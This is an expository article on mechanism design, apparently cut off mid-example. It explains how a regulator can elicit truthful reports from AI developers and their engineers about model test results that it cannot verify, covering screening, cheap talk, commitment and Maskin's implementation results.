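# Getting truthful reports of private information that the principal cannot verify

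## What it means for information to be unverifiable

Regulators, courts and employers often have to rely on other people for facts they cannot check themselves. An aviation authority learns of most near-collisions from the pilots, and an employer learns from its staff that a project is failing. These people usually have a stake in what happens next, so they may prefer to keep quiet or lie. Mechanism design, a branch of economic theory, studies which rules would make it in their interest to report truthfully.

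In his Nobel lecture, *Mechanism Design*, Eric Maskin (2007) calls the field the "engineering" side of economics. Most economists try to predict the results of a given institution, while a mechanism designer starts with a desired result and looks for an institution that would produce it. The designer usually doesn't know which outcome is right, so it can't simply order that outcome. It needs rules that get people with their own aims to reveal the information.

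### The parties and the rules

The principal is the party that sets the rules and acts on the reports, such as a regulator. An agent is a party that holds information the principal lacks and chooses what to report. The state is the fact the principal wants to learn. An agent's private information about the state is called its type, or its signal if the information is only an indication of the state.

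Suppose an AI developer tests each new model before release. The tests show either that the model has a dangerous capability (state D, with probability 0.2) or that it does not (state S, with probability 0.8). The developer sees the results, but the regulator does not. The regulator wants to restrict the release in D but not in S. A restriction costs the developer $10 million in either state.

Suppose the regulator asks for the result and restricts the release whenever the developer reports D. The developer then loses 10 by reporting D and nothing by reporting S, whatever the tests found. It therefore always reports S, so the regulator learns nothing from the report and still puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.2.

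*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models AI regulation in much the same way, with the regulator as designer and the model providers as agents who know more than it does about their data and training. Unlike the regulator in the two-state example, which must rely on the developer's report alone, this regulator can observe how a model behaves on a finite sample of test cases. It uses that noisy evidence to write licences under which a provider that breaks the requirement cannot expect to earn back its entry fee.

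A mechanism is a rule that sets which reports the agents may send and what outcome and payments follow. "Restrict if the developer reports D" is a mechanism, though a poor one. To predict what agents will do under a mechanism, economists look for an equilibrium: a plan of action for each agent such that no agent can gain by changing only its own plan. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting, given how the others behave. Some mechanisms meet a stricter standard by making truth-telling a dominant strategy, which means that the truth is each agent's best report whatever the others do.

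An example in Maskin's lecture shows how much the choice of mechanism can matter. An energy authority must pick one fuel for two consumers, Alice and Bob, and wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority does not. The obvious approach is to ask them, choose oil if both answer "1", choose gas if both answer "2", and toss a coin if they disagree. But Alice prefers gas in both states, so she always answers "2", and Bob prefers oil in both states, so he always answers "1". The authority therefore always tosses the coin and picks the right fuel half the time.

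In Maskin's example, the authority then stops asking about the state. Alice picks a row of a table and Bob simultaneously picks a column, and the authority supplies the fuel listed in that cell.

| | Bob: left | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice: top | oil | coal |
| Alice: bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Bob ranks nuclear power first, then oil, coal and gas, so he does better with the left column whichever row Alice picks. Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear power. She expects Bob to pick the left column, so she picks the top row, and the result is oil. In state 2, Alice ranks nuclear power first, then gas, coal and oil, so she does better with the bottom row whichever column Bob picks. Bob now ranks nuclear power last, so he picks the right column, and the result is gas. The authority gets the correct fuel in both states without checking anything.

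The trick works because the state changes how Alice and Bob rank the other fuels, even though neither changes their preference between gas and oil. The developer's ranking does not change, because the developer dislikes a restriction exactly as much in D as in S.

### Private, shared and provable facts

A fact is verifiable if someone can prove it to the principal or to a court. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls an aspect of the state unverifiable when whoever enforces the contract cannot ascertain it. The agents may still know it.

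Some facts are known to everyone involved but can't be proved to an outsider. The lecture notes *Lecture 6. Contracting with Unverifiable information* include an example by the economist John Moore, in which a sports club wants to repair whichever of its facilities is in the worst shape each winter. Every January all the members can see whether that is the tennis court or the football pitch, but in a legal dispute they would have a hard time proving it to a judge. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) gives the example of a house renovation, where the owner and the contractor both know how many days the plumber failed to turn up, but no outsider can establish the number.

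Applied to the developer, the cases look like this:

- If only the developer knows what the tests found, the result is private.
- If two of its engineers both watched the tests but kept nothing that would convince an outsider, several agents have observed the result and it remains unverifiable.
- If the test system wrote a log that nobody can forge, and the regulator can obtain it, the result is verifiable.

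The same result can move from one case to another when a company changes how it keeps records or when a regulator hires people who can read them. Economists call information complete when every agent knows everything relevant, including what the others want, and incomplete when the agents don't fully know this about each other. Serrano stresses that the designer is at a disadvantage either way, because even when information is complete, only the agents have it.

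A principal can make use of information that several people know but none can prove, because a contract can depend on what they report. A judge cannot enforce a contract that tells the club to repair the tennis court "if it is in worse shape", because the judge cannot tell whether the condition holds. But a judge can count votes, and so can enforce a contract that tells the club to repair whatever most members vote for. A mechanism works the same way, attaching consequences to verifiable reports of an unverifiable state. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) applies this reasoning to a buyer and a seller who both learn what a deal is worth to each of them. If no court can observe those values, the contract cannot refer to them directly, and the two parties have to play a mechanism that determines what they will do. Incentive compatibility addresses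 the separate question of whether their reports will be honest.

### The revelation principle

Mechanism design grew out of a 1930s debate over whether central planners could do as well as markets. According to Maskin, the economist Leonid Hurwicz found the debate frustrating because neither side had defined its terms. In 1960 Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every set of messages. He added incentive compatibility in 1972. The philosopher Allan Gibbard formulated the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. Several economists later extended it, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form and applied it to auctions and regulation. Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for this work.

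In a direct mechanism, each agent reports its type. By the revelation principle, if the principal can reach an outcome in an equilibrium of some mechanism, it can also reach that outcome with a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium.

*Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' scientific background to the prize, sketches the short proof. In any equilibrium of any mechanism, an agent of type *t* sends some message *m(t)*. The principal could instead ask each agent for its type and promise to treat a report of *t* exactly as the old rules treated *m(t)*. If an agent of type *t* could gain by claiming to be of type *t′*, it could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending *m(t′)* instead of *m(t)*, and the original plans would not have been an equilibrium. So nobody gains by lying, and the outcome is the same as before.

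Much of the principle's use is in showing what a regulator cannot achieve. A regulator can question a developer in endlessly many ways, such as hearings, questionnaires, rounds of negotiation and menus of licence terms. If it can show that no direct mechanism gives the outcome it wants in a truthful equilibrium, then no other way of questioning the developer will give that outcome either.

In the textbook case, a seller values an object at *w* and a buyer values it at *v*. Each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. Both could gain from a sale whenever *v* is above *w*. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no incentive-compatible direct mechanism that both people would willingly join leads to a sale in exactly those cases. By the revelation principle, no other form of bargaining does either. In a double auction, both people name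 a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's is higher. In one equilibrium, over most of the range of values, the seller asks 2*w*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.5 then asks about 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, so they don't trade, even though a sale would have given them a joint gain of 0.2. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that no mechanism produces higher total expected gains than this equilibrium.

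The revelation principle guarantees that truth-telling is *an* equilibrium of the direct mechanism, but not that the agents will play it. The same auction has infinitely many other equilibria, and in the worst of them the two people realise no gains.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, gives an example in which lying is just as stable as honesty. Two agents each have type 0 or type 1 with equal probability, and each reports a 0 or a 1. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and loses 1 if only one of them lies. Each therefore does best by lying if it expects the other to lie, so universal lying is an equilibrium, as is universal honesty. The principal could eliminate the lying equilibrium by allowing a third message that is better for an agent than any false report, but worse than the truth once nobody lies. A mechanism with this third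 message is no longer direct, and Whitmeyer shows that in this case no direct mechanism does as well unless the principal assumes that the agents will play the equilibrium it prefers, which is why the paper calls the revelation principle a "principle of optimism".

Full implementation is a more demanding goal because every equilibrium of the mechanism, including any untruthful one, must give the outcome the principal wants. Maskin showed in 1977 when a principal can achieve this with agents who all know the state. Whitmeyer proves that a principal who can set payments freely can adjust them so that truth-telling is the only equilibrium, at almost no loss to the principal. The adjustments average zero for an agent when the others are honest, so honesty stays attractive, and they eliminate every equilibrium in which somebody lies. The result assumes that each agent's type affects only that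 agent's own payoff and is statistically independent of the others' types, and that payments can be as large as necessary.

### What truth-telling can rest on

The developer's report was worthless because the same answer suited it in both states and nothing else depended on the truth. Any mechanism that does better has to assume something more about the agents or about what the principal can find out. The main candidates are these:

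- The agent's preferences may differ by state, so that it wants one outcome in D and another in S.
- Other agents may know the same fact, which lets the principal compare their reports.
- Agents may have correlated signals, so that what one of them has seen makes it more or less likely that another has seen the same, and the principal can pay each for how well its report fits the rest.
- There may be hard evidence, meaning a document or demonstration that an agent can produce only in some states, or the principal may be able to audit a report.
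- The agent may dislike lying, so that a false report costs it something even if nobody ever finds out.

How far each of these goes depends on further assumptions about beliefs and money. One is a common prior, which means that all parties start from the same probabilities and know that they do. In the example, the developer and the regulator both put the chance of D at 0.2 before the tests, and each knows that the other does. Maskin and Tirole adopt this assumption but call it "certainly strong" in a footnote. It matters because an agent considering a lie uses the prior to guess what the other agents will report. Whitmeyer shows that if the principal does not know the prior, a direct mechanism that rewards honesty under one set of probabilities may reward lying under another.

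A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average amount it stands to gain or lose. A risk-neutral developer is therefore indifferent between a certain loss of 10 and a one-in-five chance of losing 50, while a risk-averse developer prefers the certain loss. Principals can sometimes exploit risk aversion. In his 2002 article, Maskin punishes an agent with a coin toss that makes it either pay or receive a large sum. A risk-averse agent will go to some trouble to avoid the toss, though it costs a risk-neutral agent nothing on average.

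Limited liability caps what an agent can be made to pay. If the developer's assets are worth 30, a fine of 300 deters it no more than a fine of 30. For an individual employee, the cap may be a few months' salary. Many mechanisms that work in theory, including Whitmeyer's payment adjustments, rely on sums large enough to outweigh whatever else the agent would gain by lying, and a low cap can rule out sums that large.

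## One informed agent and nothing to check the report against

If the regulator restricts every release reported as D, the developer always reports S. A more complex rule can't make honesty strictly better than lying either, as long as a restriction lowers the developer's payoff by the same amount in both states. This holds even if the regulator fines the developer after some reports and pays it after others, restricts releases at random, or holds several rounds of questions.

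### Why the truth is never strictly better

By the revelation principle, we need only consider mechanisms in which the regulator asks the developer for the state. Let *V*(D) be the value to the developer of everything that follows a report of D, including any restriction, fine or payment, and define *V*(S) the same way for a report of S. Because the regulator has nothing to check the report against and the developer values each outcome the same way in both states, neither *V*(D) nor *V*(S) depends on what the tests found.

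Honesty then has to satisfy two constraints:

- In state D, the developer must not gain by reporting S, so *V*(D) ≥ *V*(S).
- In state S, the developer must not gain by reporting D, so *V*(S) ≥ *V*(D).

Both hold only if *V*(D) = *V*(S), so the developer is indifferent between the two reports. A rule that made it strictly prefer to report D when the model is dangerous would also make it report D when the model is safe.

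The regulator can still make the developer exactly indifferent between reporting D and S. Suppose it restricts the release after a report of D and pays the developer $10 million. The payment offsets the $10 million the developer loses from the restriction, leaving it as well off as if it had reported S. It has no reason to lie, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. Since one model in five is dangerous, the regulator pays an average of $2 million per model.

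The payment has to be exactly right. The developer always reports S if a restriction costs it 10.1, and always reports D if the restriction costs it 9.9. In most of mechanism design, ties like this are harmless. Laffont and Martimort (2001) remark in a footnote in *The Theory of Incentives I* that a principal can turn weak preference into strict preference at a tiny cost. That remedy fails here, because an extra dollar for reporting D is just as attractive to a developer with a safe model.

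Indifference can also support some useful communication. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller knows what each good is worth to the buyer and wants only to make a sale. Truthfully naming the better good raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to name the wrong one because the buyer is equally likely to buy whichever good is named. If the seller earned slightly more on one good, however, it would be tempted to name that one every time, and Wolitzky notes that it is unclear whether such equilibria survive small changes in preferences.

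Paying for reports of D also affects which models the developer builds. A regulator that could see the test results would restrict dangerous models, and the developer would lose 10 on each. With the payment, the developer loses nothing, so it has no financial reason to make its models safer. It can also profit from a model that few customers want. If a restriction on that model would cost only 2, the developer can report D, collect 10 and keep 8.

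The regulator could instead charge 10 after a report of S and pay nothing after D, since only the difference between the two matters. This ends the profit on unwanted models but leaves the developer 10 worse off on every valuable model, safe or dangerous. Under any rule that satisfies both constraints, a safe model earns the developer no more than a dangerous one.

### Letting the developer choose from a menu

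The proof fails if the state changes what the developer wants. Suppose the developer has to compensate people its models harm, and releasing a dangerous model without restrictions brings an expected liability of 4. A restriction still costs 10 in lost sales, but in state D it also saves the developer 4. An unrestricted release is therefore worth 10 more to the developer than a restricted one in S, but only 6 more in D.

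The regulator can now offer two options, a restricted release for free or an unrestricted release for a fee of 8. With a safe model, the developer pays 8 for something worth 10 and is 2 better off than under the restriction. With a dangerous model, it would pay 8 for something worth 6, so it accepts the restriction. Any fee between 6 and 10 has the same effect. Economists call this screening, because the developer's choice from the menu reveals its type.

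The developer never has to say anything about its tests. Laffont and Martimort stress that incentive constraints are mainly constraints on what agents choose and need not involve any communication. The fee also gives the developer a reason to build safe models, since the developer now ends up with 2 in state S and 0 in state D.

#### Single crossing

Screening works here because the developer always values extra freedom more when the model is safe. Suppose the regulator can also allow a release to a share *x* of the developer's customers, which is worth 10*x* to the developer in S and 6*x* in D. On a graph with *x* on the horizontal axis and the fee on the vertical axis, the combinations that leave the developer equally well off form a line with a slope of 10 in S and 6 in D. Any S line crosses any D line exactly once, so economists call this property single crossing.

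Single crossing limits what a regulator can achieve. Suppose it wants to allow a share *x*<sub>S</sub> for safe models and *x*<sub>D</sub> for dangerous ones. The extra fee for the safe option can be at most 10(*x*<sub>S</sub> − *x*<sub>D</sub>), or the developer of a safe model won't pay it. It must be at least 6(*x*<sub>S</sub> − *x*<sub>D</sub>), or the developer of a dangerous model will pay it too. Both conditions can hold only if *x*<sub>S</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>D</sub>. So a menu can give more freedom only to the type that values it more.

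This suits the regulator as long as safe models are worth more to release than dangerous ones. But the same skill may make a model both dangerous and valuable. For example, both criminals and paying customers may want a model that finds security holes. If a dangerous model would bring in 15 in sales, an unrestricted release is worth 15 − 4 = 11 in D and still 10 in S. Any fee that deters the developer of a dangerous model then also deters the developer of a safe one, so no menu can restrict only the dangerous models.

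#### Information rent

An information rent is the gain a principal has to leave an agent because the agent knows something the principal does not. Laffont and Martimort explain it with a buyer who orders goods from a supplier whose costs may be low or high. Say the cost is either 2 or 3 per unit, and the buyer offers a contract for 100 units at a total of 300, which just covers the higher cost. A low-cost supplier can take that contract and keep 100, so any contract meant for the low-cost supplier must leave it at least that much. The buyer can reduce the rent by ordering fewer units from a high-cost supplier, even though it would have wanted the units it gives up at that cost.

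The regulator faces the same problem if it lets dangerous models reach some customers. If it restricts dangerous models completely, it can charge almost 10 for the unrestricted release of a safe one and leave the developer almost nothing. Suppose instead that it charges 3 for a release to half the customers, which is worth 3 to the developer in D. In S the same release is worth 5, so the developer of a safe model could take it and gain 2. The full release must leave that developer at least as much, so the regulator can charge at most 8 for it. Its average income per model falls from almost 8 to 7.

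A safety regulator may not mind leaving the developer some gain on safe models, since it doesn't set fees to raise money. The gain can even be useful, because it rewards the developer for making models safe.

### When the developer can only talk

Many regulators cannot sell permissions. They listen to the developer and then do what they think best. Economists call communication cheap talk when messages cost nothing to send, nobody can prove them, and the receiver has made no promise about how to respond. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the classic model.

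A model's danger is a number *θ*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The developer knows *θ*, and the regulator chooses *a*, how strictly to restrict the release. The regulator wants *a* to equal *θ*, and its loss is (*a* − *θ*)². The developer wants *a* to equal *θ* − *b*, and its loss is the squared distance from that point. Both want stricter treatment for more dangerous models, but the developer always wants it a little laxer than the regulator does. Both know *b*, which measures their disagreement.

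If *b* = 0.1 and the regulator believed every report, a developer with a danger level of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get exactly the treatment it wants. A regulator that expected this would add 0.1 to every report, and the developer would then subtract another 0.1. Precise reports therefore cannot be truthful in equilibrium.

Vague reports can be, because a developer that wants to shade the truth a little can then do so only by making a large jump. Suppose the developer says only "low" when *θ* is below a cutoff *c* and "high" when it is above. The regulator responds to each message with the average danger it implies, which is *c*/2 after "low" and (1 + *c*)/2 after "high". A developer exactly at the cutoff must find these two responses equally good, so its preferred strictness, *c* − *b*, must lie halfway between them:

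*c* − *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = (1 + 2*c*)/4

This gives *c* = 1/2 + 2*b*, or 0.7 when *b* = 0.1. The regulator chooses a strictness of 0.35 after "low" and 0.85 after "high". A developer whose model is exactly at the cutoff wants 0.6, which is 0.25 from both. If the model is less dangerous than that, the developer prefers 0.35, and if it is more dangerous, 0.85, so the developer has no reason to lie.

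Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form, with the developer revealing only which interval contains *θ*. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and confirmed the theorem. In the uniform case, the indifference condition makes each interval 4*b* shorter than the one below it. With *b* = 0.1, three intervals would need lengths of *ℓ*, *ℓ* + 0.4 and *ℓ* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so the developer can use at most two messages. With *b* = 0.25, a second interval would have no length, so the developer's report conveys nothing.

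*Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives the general thresholds. The best equilibrium has *N* messages when the disagreement *b* is at least 1/(2*N*(*N* + 1)) and below 1/(2*N*(*N* − 1)). An equilibrium with three messages is therefore possible only when *b* is below 1/12, and even when *b* is 0.01, the best equilibrium has only seven messages.

The limit depends on the developer always wanting to err in the same direction. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), which applies cheap talk to electricity pricing, also covers senders who want a more extreme response than the receiver does at both ends of the range. Such a developer would want very safe models treated more laxly than the regulator does, and very dangerous ones more strictly. The developer and regulator agree exactly at some point in between, and equilibria then exist with any number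 of messages.

#### Where partial agreement might come from

*Truth and Deception* (2026) shows how a distaste for deceiving people can produce the same kind of partial agreement. This matters because the developer in the two-state example wants as little restriction as possible in every state, so this model may seem too generous to it. The paper's sender always wants the receiver to hold a higher belief, but it also loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between that belief and its own expectation. If *e* measures the strength of this distaste, the sender most wants to induce a belief that differs from the truth by 1/*e*.

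A developer that wants to look as safe as possible, but dislikes deceiving the regulator to a degree *e*, therefore behaves like one with *b* = 1/*e*. On the uniform scale, *e* = 10 allows two messages, while at *e* = 4 no message conveys anything. This distaste depends on the false belief the developer creates, whereas the agent in Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* dislikes lying itself. In either case, the principal has to know how strong the distaste is to interpret a report.

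#### Reports that nobody believes

Cheap talk always has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the developer's messages are unrelated to *θ* and the regulator ignores them. Neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, but both would be better off with the two messages. For *b* = 0.1, the regulator's average loss is 0.083 under babbling and 0.031 with two messages, and the developer's loss falls by the same amount.

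Wolitzky describes an argument by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel for expecting the more informative equilibrium. A developer that wants to look safe should be believable when it confesses to the worst possible model, *θ* = 1. Under babbling the regulator chooses 0.5, but a developer with that model would like 0.9, so it would gain by confessing and getting 1. With two messages it already gets 0.85, which is closer to 0.9 than 1 is, so it wouldn't gain by confessing. In the uniform case, only the equilibrium with the most messages removes the incentive to confess. The argument makes babbling less plausible without ruling it out.

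### What the regulator gains by committing itself

In cheap talk, the regulator does whatever looks best once it has heard the report. A regulator that can bind itself in advance has more options. The simplest is delegation, which lets the developer choose the strictness. The developer then always picks *θ* − *b*, and the regulator's loss is *b*². At *b* = 0.1 that is 0.01, about a third of its loss under cheap talk.

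The regulator can do better still by setting a minimum strictness of *b* and letting the developer choose any level at or above it. When *θ* is above 2*b*, the developer still picks *θ* − *b*. When *θ* is below 2*b*, the developer picks the minimum, which is closer on average to what the regulator wants than *θ* − *b* would be. The regulator's average loss is then *b*² − (4/3)*b*³, and no other minimum gives a smaller loss when *b* is at most 0.5.

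| Disagreement *b* | Most messages under cheap talk | Loss under cheap talk | Loss if the developer chooses freely | Loss with a minimum of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At *b* = 0.25, talk is useless, but a binding minimum halves the regulator's loss. At *b* = 0.5, this gain disappears because every developer picks the minimum.

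This works only if the regulator keeps its word. If the developer chooses 0.6, the regulator can work out that *θ* is 0.7 and will want to tighten the restriction to 0.7. A developer that expects this won't choose 0.6. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) makes this point about the uniform case with quadratic losses, where any disagreement makes the principal want to override the agent's recommendation.

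Commitment helps the informed sender less than it helps the receiver. *Communicating About Endogenous Issues* (2026) studies decisions with several dimensions and finds that the receiver strictly gains from committing first in almost every version of its model. If the sender commits instead, it gains only the ability to pick its favourite among the equilibria that exist without commitment.

Real regulators often have only limited power to commit. They may be able to promise money but not to give up their authority, for example. Krishna and Morgan (2004), in *Contracting for Information under Imperfect Commitment*, study such a principal and show that the best contract fully aligns the agent's interests with the principal's over only part of the range of states. The principal could align their interests over the whole range and leave every decision to the agent, but this is never optimal.

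A third party can help too. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compare arbitrators, whose recommendations both sides commit to follow, with mediators, whose recommendations are not binding. They find that a mediator should add some noise to the information it passes on, and that direct talks do as well as mediation only when the conflict between the two sides is small.

A long relationship can also partly replace commitment. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the same two parties meet repeatedly and can use only threats that they would not both want to drop later. When they are patient enough, the agent can report the exact state and the principal can respond with a compromise at least as close to its own ideal as to the agent's. With *b* = 0.1, the regulator would set strictness at most 0.05 below *θ*.

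Commitment cannot help the regulator when the developer's preferences are the same in both states, because the proof at the start of the section already allowed the regulator to promise any response.

### When the regulator does not know what the developer wants

To set a fee between 6 and 10, the regulator has to know those two numbers, and they depend on the developer's sales and legal exposure. Suppose the expected liability of 4 comes from a one-in-ten chance of harm worth 40. A developer with assets of only 15 can lose at most 15, so its expected liability is 1.5 and an unrestricted release of a dangerous model is worth 8.5 to it. It will therefore pay a fee of 8. The developer may also care about what investors infer from its choice, which changes the value of each option.

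Sales are a harder problem because they differ from model to model. Rochet and Stole (2003) observe that most work on screening assumes a single hidden characteristic, although agents typically have several. Here only the developer knows whether its model is dangerous and what sales an unrestricted release would bring. Suppose those sales are equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15, whether or not the model is dangerous, and the liability is again 4.

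With a fee of 8, the developer of a safe model accepts the restriction whenever sales are below 8, which happens 30% of the time. The developer of a dangerous model pays the fee whenever sales are above 12, also 30% of the time. The fee still reduces the share of unrestricted models that are dangerous to about 10%, from 20% if the regulator did nothing. To keep every dangerous model restricted, the regulator would have to raise the fee to 11, which would also restrict 60% of the safe ones.

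A single fee can separate all safe models from all dangerous ones only if the spread in sales is smaller than the liability. If sales always lay between 9 and 11, a fee of 8 would still separate them. Greater liability therefore makes screening more robust to variation in sales, provided the developer can pay.

Small mistakes do less harm under cheap talk. Suppose the regulator believes that *b* is 0.1 and responds with 0.35 and 0.85, but the true figure is 0.2. The developer then says "low" up to a danger level of 0.8 instead of 0.7. The average danger when it says "low" is 0.40, so the regulator's response of 0.35 is somewhat too lax, but the report is still informative.

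A more elaborate menu would not solve the problem of unknown sales. A safe model with sales of 8 and a dangerous one with sales of 12 are both worth 8 to their developers if released without restrictions. If a partial release is worth a proportional share of that, the two developers rank every combination of freedom and fee the same way. The two-constraint proof then applies to them as it did to the original developer, and no menu can make both strictly prefer to reveal which model they have. To tell them apart, the regulator needs another source of information, such as later test results that determine the value of the licence, or a report from someone else who saw the tests.

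## Several agents who know the same fact

Suppose three of the developer's engineers, Ana, Ben and Carol, watched the tests. Each knows whether the model is dangerous (state D) or safe (state S), but none can prove it. The regulator asks them separately and follows the majority, so it restricts the release if at least two say D.

Honesty is an equilibrium under this rule. If the model is dangerous and Ben and Carol say so, they outvote Ana, so she gains nothing by saying S, however much she wants the release to go ahead. Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, shows that with three or more informed agents, the same method makes truth-telling an equilibrium whatever outcome the principal wants in each state. The regulator also doesn't need the exactly calibrated payment it had to give a lone developer.

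The same argument also applies to a lie. If all three say S about a dangerous model, Ana can't change the outcome by telling the truth. Palfrey points out that any unanimous report is an equilibrium in any state. The regulator could fine an engineer who disagrees with the other two, but then Ana would strictly prefer to match the others, whether they are honest or lying. If each engineer earns a bonus when the model goes on sale, all three are better off with the unanimous lie. Saying S also never hurts an engineer, and it wins her the bonus if the other two split.

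### When every equilibrium has to be right

To rule out the unanimous lie, the regulator needs full implementation, so that the equilibria in each state lead to the outcomes it wants and to no others. Economists call the kind of equilibrium used so far a Nash equilibrium. Maskin's 1977 result identifies a condition that any fully implementable rule must satisfy, now known as Maskin monotonicity:

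Suppose the principal wants outcome *a* in one state. If the state changes and *a* does not fall relative to any other outcome in any agent's ranking, the principal must still want *a*.

Maskin and Sjostrom (2002) prove this in *Implementation Theory*. Suppose a mechanism fully implements the rule, and the regulator wants *a* in state 1. Then some set of messages must be an equilibrium in state 1 and lead to *a*. Each agent could reach certain other outcomes by changing only her own message, but in state 1 she likes none of them better than *a*. Now suppose the state changes to 2 and *a* doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. Each agent still likes none of those outcomes better than *a*, so the same messages are still an equilibrium leading to *a*. Since every equilibrium must give an outcome the regulator wants, the regulator must want *a* in state 2 as well.

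So a regulator that wants to drop *a* when the state changes needs an agent who liked some outcome *b* no better than *a* in the first state but prefers *b* to *a* in the second. Economists call her a test agent or a whistle-blower.

King Solomon's problem shows how a sensible rule, giving a child to its real mother, can fail monotonicity. In Palfrey's version, two women claim a child, and Solomon can give it to the first woman, give it to the second, cut it in half, or execute everyone. Each woman most wants the child for herself and least wants the executions. The real mother would rather lose the child than see it cut in half, while the impostor would rather see it cut in half than let the other woman have it. Suppose the first woman is the mother in state 1 and the second is the mother in state 2. When the state changes from 1 to 2, "give it to the first woman" stays at the top of the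 first woman's ranking and rises from third to second place in the other woman's. Because it falls in neither ranking, monotonicity would require Solomon to give the child to the first woman in state 2 as well, even though the second woman is the mother.

### Maskin's mechanism for three or more agents

The regulator's rule can pass the test even if all three engineers want the release in both states. Suppose an unrestricted release brings each engineer a bonus of $10,000. If the model is dangerous, she also expects to lose $4,000 because of the damage to her reputation. A restricted release brings her nothing. In thousands of dollars, four possible outcomes are worth this much to her:

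| Outcome | Safe model (S) | Dangerous model (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | 10 | 6 |
| Restricted release, and she receives 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Unrestricted release, and she pays 8 | 2 | −2 |
| Restricted release | 0 | 0 |

When the state changes from S to D, the unrestricted release falls below the restriction with a payment of 8. When it changes from D to S, the plain restriction falls below the release for which she pays 8. The rule is therefore monotonic.

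Maskin's second condition, no veto power, requires the principal to want any outcome that all the agents, or all but one, rank first. Without payments, the regulator's rule breaks this condition, because all three engineers rank an unrestricted release first even in D. But if the regulator can divide a fixed sum among the engineers, each one's favourite outcome gives her as much money as possible at the others' expense. No two engineers then share a favourite, so the condition holds automatically.

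Maskin proved that with at least three agents, these two conditions together are enough for full implementation. His proof constructs what economists now call the canonical mechanism. Each engineer announces a state, an outcome and a whole number from 1 to 3, and the regulator applies three rules:

1. If all three announce the same state, along with the same outcome, and the regulator wants that outcome in that state, it carries it out.
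2. If two engineers agree and one dissents, the dissenter gets the outcome she announced, but only if she would not prefer it to theirs in the state they claim. Otherwise the regulator carries out the outcome the other two announced.
3. In every other case, the regulator adds up the three numbers and divides by three. The remainder picks out one engineer, who gets the outcome she announced.

Suppose the model is dangerous, but all three announce S and an unrestricted release. Ana can instead announce a restricted release with a payment of 8 to herself. If the model were safe, as the others claim, this would leave her worse off, so rule 2 gives her what she asked for. Because the model is actually dangerous, she ends up with 8 instead of 6, so the unanimous lie is not an equilibrium. A false alarm is not an equilibrium either, because Ana would pay 8 to get a safe model released and still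 be 2 better off.

Suppose the model is dangerous and all three truthfully announce D and a restriction. If Ana alone dissents, rule 2 offers her only outcomes that she likes no better than the restriction. She therefore gains nothing by dissenting, and honesty is an equilibrium.

Rule 3 breaks up any other disagreement. Whenever the engineers disagree, at least two of them could each get her favourite outcome by changing what she announces. They can't both have their favourites already, so at least one of them will change her message. The only stable announcements are therefore unanimous ones that lead to the right outcome. The regulator never has to pay the 8, because it is enough that Ana could claim it.

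The regulator does need to know how the engineers' rankings change with the state. If Ana lost only 1 in reputation from a dangerous release, the release would be worth 9 to her, and she wouldn't give it up for 8. The engineers also have to know the state and each other's rankings. Palfrey sees such abstract mechanisms as ways to prove that a solution exists, and expects that most practical applications could omit much of their complexity.

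### When all the engineers want the finding hidden

Now suppose the engineers care only about their bonuses, so an unrestricted release is worth 10 to each of them in both states. Nobody's ranking changes with the state, so by monotonicity the regulator can fully implement only a rule that gives the same outcome in both. This is because the engineers play the same game whether the model is safe or dangerous, so any equilibrium in one state is also an equilibrium in the other.

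As with the lone developer, a reward doesn't help, because Ana would be just as willing to raise a false alarm about a safe model to collect it. The regulator therefore cannot get the truth by setting colleagues against each other if they all want a finding hidden and their preferences don't depend on what it is. This is true even if three hundred engineers know the result. The regulator can make honesty an equilibrium more easily with a group of informed engineers than with a lone developer, but it cannot make them choose that equilibrium over the one in which they lie.

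The condition may be easier to meet in practice than it sounds, because it requires only one engineer whose ranking changes in the right way. She might be personally liable for harm or unwilling to see people hurt.

### Accepting a small chance of the wrong outcome

In Solomon's case the women's rankings change with the state, but the outcome he wants to drop doesn't fall in either woman's ranking. Hitoshi Matsushima (1988) and Dilip Abreu and Arunava Sen (1991) showed how virtual implementation can use such changes. The principal accepts a lottery that picks the right outcome with probability close to 1 and every other outcome with a small probability.

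Suppose that when the first woman is the mother, Solomon wants to give her the child with 97% probability and to choose each of the other three outcomes with 1% probability. A midwife also knows the truth, so there are three agents, as the general theorem requires. The second woman is the real mother, but both women and the midwife say the first is.

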